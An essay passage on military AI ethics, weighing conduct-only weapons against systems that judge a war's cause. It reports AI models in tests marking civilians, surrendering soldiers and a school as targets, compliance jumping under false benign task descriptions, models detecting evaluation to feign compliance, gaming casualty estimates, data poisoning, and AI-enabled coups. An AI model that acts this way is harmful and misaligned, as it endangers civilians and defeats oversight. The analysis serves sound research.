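Renzo thinks Jason's jailer is a poor model for the soldier because the prisoner lives under the authority of the court that convicted him. The jailer must lock the door because he has a duty to respect the court's decisions, and the same duty may require the prisoner to accept his sentence. The people of an invaded country did not elect the parliament that voted for the invasion, and they have no duty to respect its decisions. McMahan raises the same difficulty when he asks how a soldier's ties to his fellow citizens could make it right to kill a stranger.

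Estlund returned to the problem in *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), part of a symposium on Renzo's work that the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* published with Renzo's replies. Estlund agrees that the victims suffer a wrong, but argues that it does not follow that the soldier commits it, since the government alone may do so. The logic is sound, but Renzo finds the result puzzling, because if the innocence of the people in the barracks is a reason for a government not to order their deaths, it is surely also a reason for the pilot not to kill them.

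Estlund then tries to show that an order can carry enough moral weight to justify killing. He invents a war whose figures loosely follow estimates from Ukraine. Crushia invades Nukraine with at least a million soldiers, most of whom it has forced to fight. They kill or severely injure about 450,000 people, so the average Crushian soldier has less than an even chance of seriously harming anyone, and at most moments he threatens nobody. Estlund also assumes that Crushia would not go on to kill large numbers of people if Nukraine surrendered. If only preventing death and injury could justify killing, Nukraine would have to surrender, which many people would find hard to accept. Yet they may also doubt that a private citizen could permissibly shoot the same conscripts without orders. If they are right on both points, the order is what makes the killing permissible.

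Renzo replies that people have a vital interest in governing themselves, and that protecting this interest can justify lethal force. An order may also be needed, but only as a precondition, just as being 18 is a legal precondition for drinking alcohol in many countries but not a reason to drink. Renzo seems right, since Nukraine's soldiers have a country to defend as well as an order to defend it, whereas soldiers on the unjust side have only the order. But Estlund wants to show only that the great moral weight of killing does not *obviously* defeat the authority of an order, and the example does make this defeat less obvious.

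Renzo's argument also has trouble accounting for outsiders. As Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, understands him, outsiders too are safer if legitimate states can command armies, because such states seldom order unjust wars and the groups that would otherwise fight would care less about justice. Christiano doubts this, since ordinary police could suppress most such groups. He also suggests a different comparison, with a world where a state's order to fight binds soldiers only if the war is just. Renzo answers that soldiers in that world would have to judge each war before they knew whether the order bound them, and would sometimes stay out of a war that was needed to prevent a catastrophe. This answer depends on who makes fewer mistakes, so it justifies obedience only to governments that judge wars better than their own soldiers do.

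The philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji answers the victims more directly. In *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience* (2011), he treats the traditional rules of war as a kind of contract that benefits everyone who lives under it. States gain armies they can rely on in an emergency, and soldiers no longer have to judge each war for themselves. In return, soldiers on every side give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers. This contract creates a moral division of labor in which governments answer for the cause and soldiers for their conduct. If the defenders in the barracks accepted these terms when they joined the army, the invader's pilot does not violate their rights by bombing them.

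Christopher Kutz (2025), in *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, gives an example of what states gain from soldiers' obedience. A small country can deter a large neighbor only if it can count on its allies' soldiers to come when their governments send them. If each soldier first made up his own mind about the dispute, the alliance would be worth much less.

The gains are real, but the soldiers' consent is doubtful. A conscript never agreed to anything, and a volunteer who joins up to protect her own country probably doesn't think she has agreed to let an invader kill her. The civilians who die as lawful collateral damage are not in any army, so an agreement among soldiers cannot cover them.

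### How sure a soldier can be

Kutz tests Renzo's threshold on a soldier called Jose, who volunteers in a reasonably just state. Some people at home call the war illegal, but Jose reads the papers, hears the government's answers and goes abroad to fight. Years later, most lawyers agree that the war rested on false or invented claims. Kutz doubts that a soldier in Jose's position could ever have reached the threshold, because the government has a reply to every criticism. If hardly anyone reaches it, Renzo's compromise becomes the traditionalist view in practice.

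Christiano (2025), in *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, has the opposite worry. In a democracy, people on both sides of an argument are often confident and have good reasons. Suppose the majority thinks a probable future attack justifies striking first, while the minority would strike only if the attack were nearly certain. The majority wins after a long debate. On Renzo's view, the confident members of the minority may refuse to fight. Christiano thinks even they have a duty to go along, because respecting a fair vote is how people treat their fellow citizens as equals when they disagree.

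Kutz thinks almost nobody would meet the threshold, while Christiano fears that half the country might. Which is right depends on how much confidence Renzo requires, which he never specifies in terms a soldier could apply.

Neither critic concludes that soldiers should simply obey. Christiano thinks soldiers face a dilemma between their duties to fellow citizens and their duties to the people they are about to attack, who had no vote. Kutz thinks the soldier's situation is tragic because he does wrong whatever he chooses. Kutz imagines Jose meeting Hana, a villager whose husband died because of what Jose did. Jose cannot decently tell her that his decision was rational at the time and that she should take her complaint to his president. She may forgive him, but forgiveness implies that he did something wrong.

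Renzo's test for a real dilemma is whether each side could legitimately complain if it lost. Hana plainly could. But if Jose had refused because he was confident, on good evidence, that the war was unjust, his fellow citizens could hardly complain that he should have gone and killed innocent people anyway. So a soldier who is sure enough faces no dilemma. If Jose was less sure than that, Renzo thinks he was justified in going and should still regret it, like a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Luciano Venezia and Rodrigo Sánchez Brígido (*Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, 2023) deny that Jose was justified at all, since he had no good reason to kill those people. Renzo says this assumes what they need to prove, that a duty to obey cannot supply the reason.

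Estlund thinks the threshold leaves out the scale of the harm. Suppose a soldier correctly believes that obeying would help bring about the collapse of civilization, but isn't quite sure enough to meet the threshold. Renzo's rule seems to require him to obey. Renzo replies that such a soldier must investigate much harder than usual, and that civilization may equally depend on soldiers who obey despite their doubts. But wrongly obeying and wrongly disobeying are equally likely only if the orders that soldiers doubt are for just wars as often as unjust ones, and Renzo gives no evidence that they are.

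Kutz thinks Renzo's model works for orders about conduct in war. A soldier told to shell a working hospital should refuse, because the rule is clear and his training covers exactly this case. If intelligence says that a former hospital now holds weapons and military lawyers have approved the strike, he should follow the order unless he sees something that contradicts the intelligence. The rules about starting wars are less clear, and Kutz doubts that this will ever change. Strong states benefit from vague rules, the permanent members of the Security Council can veto any finding against themselves, and governments can interpret "self-defense" very broadly.

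This is the symposium's best support for a conduct-only system. It suggests that a soldier or a machine can reliably apply the rules of conduct but would often have to guess whether the war was justified. Yet Kutz himself lists Russia's war on Ukraine among the clearest cases. The vagueness of the law is a good reason for a machine to stay out of disputed wars, but it doesn't justify ignoring the illegality of a war when it is obvious.

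### What is left when a machine carries out the order

According to these arguments, soldiers have duties because they are people. A drone has made no promise and has no fellow citizens to treat as equals. It cannot have Renzo's duty to support just institutions, and it does not benefit from Benbaji's contract, because it has no conscience to relieve or life to risk.

But suppose the prison replaces Jason with an electronic lock. Nobody would say the lock has a duty to respect the verdict. We would still object if an engineer who thought the prisoner innocent had secretly programmed it to open at midnight, because the engineer would have overruled the jury. This part of Estlund's argument is about which people should decide, whether a person or a machine carries out the decision, so it applies to an engineer who designs a drone as much as to one who designs a lock.

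The claim may be stronger against engineers than against soldiers. A soldier who refuses to fight takes one person out of the war, but a company that builds systems to judge a war's cause could ground an entire air force with one rule, even after a parliament had voted for the war. On Christiano's view of democracy, the company's engineers would then have treated millions of voters as less than their equals. Voters can remove a government that starts a disastrous war, and the leaders who ordered it can be prosecuted for aggression where a court has jurisdiction, but the company's managers answer to its shareholders.

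Renzo comes close to this point in a footnote. The philosopher Victor Tadros argued that people could solve coordination problems without any authority, by agreeing to follow a machine that picked an answer at random. Renzo replies that it is the agreement that solves the problem, and that the hard cases are those where people have not agreed. Citizens of a democracy have not agreed to let a supplier's software decide which wars are just.

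Estlund's idea that the wrong belongs to the government also applies better to a drone than to Jose. Jose had a conscience and pulled the trigger, so Hana can reasonably hold him responsible. If a drone killed her husband in a lawful strike, her complaint about the war should go to the president who ordered it, because no soldier chose to carry out the order.

Other parts of the case for obedience are weaker for machines than for soldiers. On Renzo's account, soldiers obey by default partly because they lack the time and information to check every order. Software might check a government's public claims in minutes, so the burden of checking is a weak reason for a machine to obey. The need for coordination remains, though. If two suppliers' systems reached different conclusions about the same invasion, a country under attack might be able to use only half its drones.

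If engineers built Renzo's threshold into software, the system would obey by default but refuse when it had strong enough grounds to think the war unjust, so it would not be a conduct-only system. The nearest design is a flagging system, although Renzo's standard of "sufficiently confident" is looser than that system's "manifestly illegal".

If machines replaced soldiers, states would still gain a dependable defense from Benbaji's division of labor, and the small country in Kutz's example might trust its allies' drones more than their soldiers. An aggressor would gain just as much. But the soldier's side of the bargain would disappear. If the people in the barracks did accept a risk from enemy soldiers, they did so in return for the right to attack those soldiers on the same terms. It is hard to see why that exchange should cover a machine whose destruction costs the invader only money.

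Replacing soldiers also removes a source of information that Estlund thinks a democracy needs. He considers soldiers' opinions about a war more important to the public decision than a jailer's opinion of a verdict. Soldiers see conditions on the ground before and during a war and may notice that the official account is false. He wants governments to hear their objections and warns against leaders who suppress dissent for political reasons in the name of discipline. An army of obedient drones would raise no such objections. A system that reported doubts might replace some of the lost information, even if it never refused an order.

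Estlund's remarks about resignation suggest how a supplier can object without overruling the voters. A company that states in its contract which wars its systems will not fight resembles a jailer who resigns with due notice, because the government can accept the terms or buy elsewhere. A hidden rule that shuts down the drones when a war begins is more like Elizabeth rigging the switch.

### Which governments and which wars

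Estlund's conditions determine in which wars democratic authority supports an obedient system. The table assumes that every strike complies with the rules of conduct.

| War | Does Estlund's argument support an obedient system? |
|---|---|
| After open debate, a democracy attacks a neighbor that it reasonably but wrongly believes is about to invade | Yes. The mistake is honest and within the range of error |
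| A democracy attacks because its leaders have invented the evidence of a threat | No. The mistake is not honest |
| An elected president invades a friendly country's territory without asking the legislature | Almost certainly not. The order bypassed both the legal procedure and the public debate |
| A dictatorship that bans criticism invades its neighbor | No. Nobody is honestly examining whether the war is just |
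| The same dictatorship defends itself against an unprovoked invasion | The argument does not apply, because it concerns unjust wars and this one is just |

A conduct-only system behaves the same way in all five wars. How often real governments meet Estlund's conditions is a factual question, but whatever the answer, the argument from democratic authority does not cover the wars in the second, third and fourth rows. It therefore cannot justify supplying such systems to every government, or to any government for every war.

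In the symposium, Christiano and Renzo disagree about the last row. Christiano thinks that a mostly unjust state may still have authority when it resists a wrongful attack. Renzo objects that such a state cannot separate its wars from its other injustices, since the taxes that pay for the army also pay for persecution. He compares it to a crime family that feeds the poor but gains no right to command anyone by doing so. Drones add a further problem, because a dictatorship will still have them after its war of defense, and they will work just as well for invading another country.

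A supplier can judge what kind of government it is selling to, but it can't know which wars that government will fight ten years later. An elected leader may inherit drones from an honest predecessor and then invent a threat. Somebody has to check Estlund's conditions again before each war, and a system that follows only the rules of conduct will not do it.

The instruction to ignore whether the right authority approved the war is hard to defend on democratic grounds. If the system obeys because the decision belongs to the public and its representatives, it matters whether the representatives made that decision. An engineer could leave the representatives to judge whether the war is just and still require a record of the legislature's vote for it before the weapons would work, with an exception for defending against an attack already under way. This requirement would block the invasion in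 the third row, unless the president managed to present it as self-defense, but not the one in the second row, because legislators can vote for a war based on invented evidence.

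## The argument from predictability and verification

Predictability may give a supplier a reason, independent of democracy, to prefer a conduct-only system even if it distrusts every government. Engineers can test in advance whether a machine will spare a hospital, but not whether it will judge the next war correctly. A weapon whose behavior nobody can predict is dangerous even if its designers mean well.

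### What engineers can test

A test needs cases and an answer key, and engineers can supply both for the rules of conduct. They can build thousands of scenes like the depot beside the school, varying the hour, the size of the bomb and the number of pupils, and ask military lawyers to mark the right response to each. Most of the facts that matter are close to the target. After a real strike, video and rubble will often show whether the system made a mistake.

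Suppose a government orders an attack on a neighbor because it believes the neighbor is about to invade. Checking that belief requires intercepted messages, informers' reports and a judgment about the intentions of a few leaders, who may not have decided yet. The government will be reluctant to load its most sensitive intelligence into thousands of drones, any of which the enemy might capture. Even a system with all of that intelligence would have to decide how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first, and lawyers disagree about that.

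O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list several advantages of law over morality as a standard for machines, including that law has established ways of settling disputes about its meaning. This is largely true of the rules of conduct, since courts have tried many people for war crimes. It is much less true of the rules on starting wars, because American courts have refused to rule on them and a veto can block the Security Council. The workshop also discussed systems that judge an action by predicting what a court would decide, but these would have no decision to predict where courts refuse to rule.

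Test cases for decisions about war are also scarce. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, engineers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. To show that it errs on fewer than one strike in 500, they would therefore need it to handle about 1,500 varied scenes without error. A good test range could provide that many. But states have fought only a few dozen wars against each other since 1945, so a perfect score on all of them would show only that the system's error rate is below about one in ten.

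Even that score would be suspect, because test questions can leak into a model's training data, as O'Keefe and colleagues warn. Any large language model's training data covers the invasion of Kuwait many times over, so a model that condemns the invasion may be repeating the historians' verdict. Invented wars are a poor substitute because whoever writes the scenario decides what the leaders intended and what the secret files contain, and a real system would have to find these things out.

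| What testers need to know | Rules of conduct | Rules on starting a war |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the facts? | Mostly near the target, where sensors can check them | Often in secret files or in leaders' heads |
| How many test cases are there? | Thousands of staged or simulated scenes | A few dozen modern wars between states |
| Who can supply the right answers? | Military lawyers for many cases, and courts for some | Lawyers agree on the clearest wars and dispute many others |
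| When does an error come to light? | Often within days | Perhaps years later, when archives open, or never |
| How far does one error reach? | Usually one strike | Every unit that runs the system |

The contrast is weakest for wars whose legality is easiest to judge. The Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began, and a system could have judged the invasion without intelligence reports, because nothing secret could have made it lawful. The difficulty of testing is therefore a strong objection to a cause-judging system but a much weaker one to a flagging system.

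### Commanders, allies and forged evidence

A commander can plan around the refusals of a conduct-only system. If a drone will not drop a large bomb beside a school, the commander can choose a smaller one or wait until evening. A system that has judged the whole war unlawful will refuse however the plan is changed, and it might reach that judgment on the third day, when troops have crossed a river and are waiting for air cover. Allies would face the same uncertainty, which would weaken the deterrence that Kutz's small country depends on.

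Early experiments gave commanders little reason for confidence. Salon's *Does AI want to nuke us?* (2024) describes one in which American researchers put five language models in charge of fictional countries. Most of the models escalated even when the scenario began without a conflict, and the researchers called the escalations "sudden and hard-to-predict". One model explained its decision to open peace negotiations by reciting the opening text of *Star Wars*. The experiment is weak evidence about current systems, because those models are several generations old and running an imaginary country is a different task from judging whether a war is lawful.

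Deliberate deception is a more lasting worry. Shooting down 1,000 drones is expensive, but if they all use the same model to judge whether a war's cause is just, an enemy could try to ground them by tricking that model into identifying their government as the aggressor. The enemy might stage a border incident, forge an order to attack, or flood the internet with reports that the government had faked its case for war. It could also tamper with the model's training data years earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to let an attacker trigger unwanted behavior. It also found that skilled attackers who had ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time.

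An enemy can also deceive a conduct-only system, for example by painting a red cross on the roof of an ammunition depot. But that protects only one depot, and a second drone or a human observer may see people carrying shells inside. If drones also judged the decision for war, a successful lie about how the war began would stop all of them at once, and they could not check it by observing the battlefield.

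The system's own government can lie to it too. Leaders who invent a threat will give false evidence to their machines as readily as to their parliament. A system that judges whether a war is just would then be least reliable in one of the cases where people most want it to refuse to fight.

### Two illustrative calculations

Both examples use invented numbers. In the first, governments give 100 orders to use force, each in a separate dispute, and 20 of the orders are illegal. A cause-judging system correctly classifies 90% of the illegal orders and 90% of the lawful ones.

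| | System refuses | System obeys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal orders | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful orders | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The system stops 18 of the 20 illegal uses of force, but it also wrongly refuses eight legal orders, so nearly a third of its 26 refusals are mistakes. Some of these mistakes may leave a country under attack without its drones. A person could reasonably accept that in exchange for stopping 18 illegal attacks. But these figures assume the system is right 90% of the time, which nobody could measure beforehand. If it were right only 70% of the time, it would refuse 38 orders, 24 of them wrongly.

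The same arithmetic applies to a conduct-only system, and the result looks worse in a disciplined army, where illegal orders are rarer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 strike orders are illegal. At 90% accuracy, the system would rightly refuse 18 orders and wrongly refuse 98. It would have to judge roughly 99.8% of the lawful orders correctly for only one refusal in ten to be wrong.

That is a demanding target, but engineers can at least measure how far they are from it. A wrong refusal also usually holds up one strike rather than a country's defense. Designers of either system can reduce wrong refusals by having it refuse only in the clearest cases, though it will then miss more illegal orders.

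In the second example, 1,000 soldiers receive orders to fight in a lawful war. Each decides independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the war is illegal. About 100 will refuse, and a commander can plan for this because the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130.

If 1,000 drones running copies of one model replace the soldiers, and the model has the same 10% chance of misjudging this war, the average is still 100 refusals. But if the copies receive the same information and respond identically, there is a 90% chance that none of them refuses and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

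If the war is illegal and the error rates stay the same, about 900 of the soldiers will refuse, but there is a one in ten chance that all the drones will fight. Anyone who hopes that machines will restrain an aggressor should worry about that chance as much as the commander worries about losing the whole fleet.

In practice, soldiers' errors are not independent, because soldiers watch the same news and take cues from one another. Copies of a language model can give different answers because their inputs differ or because the software picks words partly at random. But copies judging a war would all draw on much the same public record, so their errors would probably be far more alike than their errors about what is on a particular roof.

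### Language models in a simulated war

The engineering case assumes that a system's conduct can be tested and that the system can pass. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the experiment with fictional countries to measure how often three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, choose unlawful targets.

In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included 15 kinds of strike. Five hit military targets, five hit plainly civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five hit dual-use ones such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran 90 simulations in total. Each model played ten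 set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The difference in civilian strikes between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either. The region made no clear difference to civilian strikes.

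Drinkall also used past attacks to give each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what any of them would do in a war. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and each casualty figure rests on only three historical attacks. No human officers played the same scenarios, so nobody knows whether they would have done better. Newer models have replaced all three, and Drinkall did not test versions adapted for military use.

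The experiment also shows a weakness in testing one act at a time. Six countries taking up to three actions per turn for 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so even Llama chose a civilian target only about once in 70. A tester who gave it 20 separate decisions would probably have seen nothing wrong. Strikes on civilian targets also became more frequent late in the simulations. A machine's tendency to break the law may depend on everything that has happened since the first turn, even though the law applies to each strike separately. Engineers can still test for this if they simulate whole campaigns.

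### Drone and satellite images

In November, the evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which covers much newer models and includes pictures for them to interpret. The researchers tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

For the first test, the researchers built a three-dimensional model of an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine and placed almost 200 camera views in it. The scenes contained soldiers and armored vehicles as well as civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and the researchers asked AI models to mark the military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses. In one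 scene it marked around 14 civilians. Models from several companies marked soldiers who were surrendering.

In the second test, a model reported whether people were visible in drone images. When it reported people, the researchers showed it the same place after a simulated strike. Most models continued the task after seeing casualties. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults (civilians or surrendering soldiers) and two small children before it refused to continue.

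The third test used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials, but that the experiment did not establish that Claude played any part in the real strike. OpenAI's three models never marked the school when the researchers asked plainly.

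Refusals varied greatly with how the researchers described the task. When asked plainly, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, marked at least one target in drone images in 6% of its responses. When the researchers gave it a false, harmless-sounding account of the purpose, the figure rose to 92%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 it rose from 36% to 82%. No automatic filter blocked any of the requests.

Refusals also varied between versions of the same product. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link Anthropic's change to the new constitution it published in January 2026, a document on how Claude should behave. They point out that it drops an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The constitution may explain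 the change, but comparing two versions cannot separate its effect from everything else the company changed.

Vals AI did not specifically assess accuracy, compliance with the laws of war or performance in real military work. The percentage of responses with "at least one target" measures willingness to mark targets, not compliance. A conduct-only system is supposed to mark tanks and leave ambulances alone. A model that refused every request would look safest on this measure but would be useless for that purpose. The relevant failures are the responses that marked ambulances, civilians or surrendering soldiers.

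An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the examples clearly broke the company's rules and that the study assessed image recognition, not competence in military operations. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* also notes that the study concerned commercial models, and companies may supply different ones to armed forces. But the swings between versions would also be a problem for armed forces, which could not assume that test results for one version would hold for the next.

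The effect of the false descriptions counts against both designs. A conduct-only system relies on what its operators tell it about the mission, as the drug boats showed. A cause-judging system would rely on its operators even more, because a camera cannot show the purpose of a war.

The Minab strike also shows that information about a target and its surroundings can be wrong. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* cites a preliminary investigation, reported by the *New York Times*, that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. If a system's data list a school as part of a military base, the system can apply every rule of conduct correctly and still bomb the school. Unlike secret evidence about a war, this information can be checked again before the strike, for example with a new image that may show children in the yard.

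### Why the rules of conduct are hard for machines

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), writing at the US Military Academy at West Point, discusses Arkin's claim that robots might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Schieman thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow a law because it comes so easily to them.

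One difficulty is that the rules vary widely in precision. They range from computer commands, which specify an exact condition and response, to moral rules such as "treat people with respect", which cover countless situations and specify very little. Laws fall at various points in between, and a machine has to handle all of these rules together.

Legal language is also vague. The First Additional Protocol requires forces to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. How much this rule forbids depends on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman compares this to telling a child not to hit anyone "unless it is strictly necessary".

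Finally, nobody can apply the rules one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers interpret as a ban on assassination in wartime, though few readers would guess that from the words. The rules also sometimes conflict. The law protects vehicles that carry the red cross, but in some wars people have collected the wounded in unmarked cars. Rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on such cars because fighters also used them to recover weapons. The purpose of the medical rule suggests sparing the car even when the rules of engagement permit the attack.

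Language models have made the vagueness of "reasonable" a smaller obstacle than it was when Schieman wrote. O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams, where GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022. They also describe research in which models' judgments of what is reasonable closely resembled those of human jurors. But a drone has to work out from a picture the facts that an exam would state in words, and the models that marked ambulances as targets failed to do that.

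Vague rules remain hard to test. Test designers can write an answer key for "Is this a marked ambulance?" but not for "How many deaths would be excessive?" For proportionality, they can at best compare the system with a panel of experienced commanders and lawyers and accept any answer within the panel's range. The claim that engineers can verify conduct is therefore strongest for the principle of distinction and weakest for proportionality.

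Schieman also considers the objection that commanders may not care whether a machine understands the law, so long as its behavior complies. He has some sympathy with this, but he points out that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would not learn the rule that deliberately targeting civilians is always illegal, only something that closely resembles it. The machine might follow the rule in every test and still break it on a battlefield unlike any of the examples, so a perfect score on 1,500 scenes supports conclusions only about scenes of the same kind.

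Driverless cars give some idea of the work involved. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that Waymo collected millions of miles of driving data and ran rigorous evaluations, and its cars still operate only in limited, carefully mapped places. Nobody has done the same for autonomous weapons, which would also face enemies who disguise themselves to fool them, a problem driverless cars don't have with other drivers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called current frontier systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

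### When good behavior in tests does not last

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that lawmakers could give AI agents legal duties but doubts that engineers can make the agents keep them. The proposal's developers acknowledge that no current method can guarantee compliance in advance. Some capable models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior to pass. Hernandez Delgado calls the risk "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law while somebody is checking and breaks it later.

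Even an agent that follows the rules may satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. Suppose engineers reward a targeting system for destroying targets while keeping its own estimate of civilian deaths below a limit. The system could learn either to spare more civilians or simply to lower its estimates. Engineers could try to train it to respect the purpose of the law instead, but Hernandez Delgado argues that this requires the moral and social judgment that law-following was supposed to make unnecessary.

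This critique applies at least as strongly to a cause-judging system, so it gives no reason to prefer that design to a conduct-only one. It does weaken the claim that a conduct-only system will be predictable just because its rules are. One partial remedy is to keep the rules in fixed formulas outside the language model, in something like Arkin's governor. Engineers could then check the formulas exhaustively and use statistical testing only for the part that identifies people and objects. The system could still act on a mistaken identification, but nothing the model generated could override a prohibition. Hernandez Delgado would add monitoring after deployment and the power to restrict a system that misbehaves.

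Laboratory tests also leave out the people who use the system. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that evaluators should test the model together with its data, its operators and the pace of their work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. A model that performs well when a lawyer has an hour to review its output may do much worse under those conditions, because soldiers have little time to catch its errors.

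Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law. Little such proof is public. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* finds a lack of evidence that military AI complies with even basic principles of safety engineering. The United States also now has fewer officials to demand such proof. Shoker and Dorsey report that the staff of the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025.

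## The objection that such systems would serve aggressors

Suppose engineers solved every testing problem and built a conduct-only system that never broke a rule of war. The invader's drone would still kill the 200 people asleep in the barracks, and the invader could count on it to do so. The objection starts from that dependability:

1. A war of aggression needs a large number of people who are willing to fight it.
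2. Some of them may refuse if they think the war is wrong, and leaders have to consider that risk before they start one.
3. Conduct-only systems can take these people's place, and they never consider whether the war is just.
4. So a leader with enough of these systems can start a war without running the risk.
5. Soldiers are more likely to refuse an unjust war than a just one, so aggressors gain more from the change than defenders do.

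Whether leaders really fear refusal by their soldiers is a historical question. Some people who raise the objection are thinking instead of voters, who may put up with a war more easily if none of their own soldiers die in it. Others are thinking of the invaded people and their supporters abroad, who may resist less if the invader obeys the rules of conduct. These are separate claims, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

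### Nobody left to refuse

McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, argues that until recently a government could not fight an unjust war without the help of a great many people, including soldiers, and had to convince them that they were doing nothing immoral. Nuclear weapons changed this in principle, but they are so risky, even for the side that fires them, that leaders have rarely been much tempted to use them. McMahan worries more about weapons that could launch themselves once leaders had decided on war, choose their own targets and attack with reasonable care for civilians. A government with enough of these weapons could fight an unjust war without having to convince so many people to take part.

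He has a personal stake in this. Revisionists like him want soldiers to think about the cause of a war, partly to make it harder for governments to start unjust wars, but that approach cannot work on a drone.

McMahan's essay on conscientious objection explains why he expects so much from soldiers. A state that punishes soldiers for refusing to fight gets a more reliable army for its just wars, but it also deters refusal in its unjust ones. McMahan thinks governments would be less likely to attempt an unjust war if they feared mass refusal, which would humiliate them. He also thinks soldiers would refuse mostly when a war is unjust. People tend to believe that their own country's war is just, and soldiers who expect to fight have an extra motive to believe it, so a soldier who objects anyway is probably right.

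A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that difference. Suppose an invader and a defender have 1,000 soldiers each, and 30% of the invader's soldiers would refuse to fight but only 5% of the defender's. If both sides replace their soldiers with an equal number of equally effective drones, the invader's usable force grows 43%, from 700 to 1,000, and the defender's grows about 5%, from 950 to 1,000. But if only 2% would refuse on either side, both gain about 2%, and the argument about soldiers becomes almost irrelevant. A dictatorship that shoots deserters may be close to this second case, though it needs guards and informers to enforce obedience, and an army of machines would let it do without them too.

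The obvious reply is that defenders gain too, and McMahan accepts this up to a point. He agrees that weapons that keep their operators out of danger are plainly good in the hands of people fighting a just war, and he expects them to make governments less reluctant to stop a massacre abroad. But nobody can restrict the weapons to just wars, so they may also weaken the deterrence of aggression. He treats this as a trade-off and does not say which effect is larger.

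Whether such systems would help aggressors more than defenders probably depends on what each side lacks. A small country under attack may have too few soldiers even if its people are willing to fight, and drones would help it a great deal. An aggressor with a large population may struggle to find enough people willing to fight, and drones would solve that problem. Once both sides have replaced their soldiers with drones, the number of factories matters more than the number of recruits, which favors rich countries over poor ones, whichever of them started the war.

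### An army loyal to one person

A leader who no longer needs willing soldiers abroad can also do without them at home. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely.

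Even dictators depend on other people to run the army, the government and the economy. In established democracies, military coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. With an automated army, a single person might carry out a coup without human supporters. Only part of the army would need to be automated, since plotters have taken power with a few battalions when they could keep the rest from intervening.

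The report describes a plausible way this could happen. During a crisis with a rival power, officials rush to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander in chief, he must be able to command them. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots obey him even when his orders are illegal. These robots would closely resemble the AI henchmen that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn about.

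Conduct-only systems would refuse to shoot lawmakers or peaceful protesters, but they would not reliably stop a coup. They might obey an order to surround the parliament, close the roads and occupy the television stations without firing a shot, because none of this breaches the rules on how force may be used in war. Because they leave every question of political authority to the government, they could also have trouble determining whose orders to follow when two people both claim to be the government.

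Forethought wants military AI to follow the law and sometimes to refuse orders even when a military leader insists that they are legal. It also recommends that governments buy from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough systems to stage a coup. Dividing command this way should work better against coups than against foreign wars. It stops a president who acts alone, but a president, cabinet and general staff who all want to invade a neighbor can still order every unit to do so.

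### Leaders who pay less for starting a war

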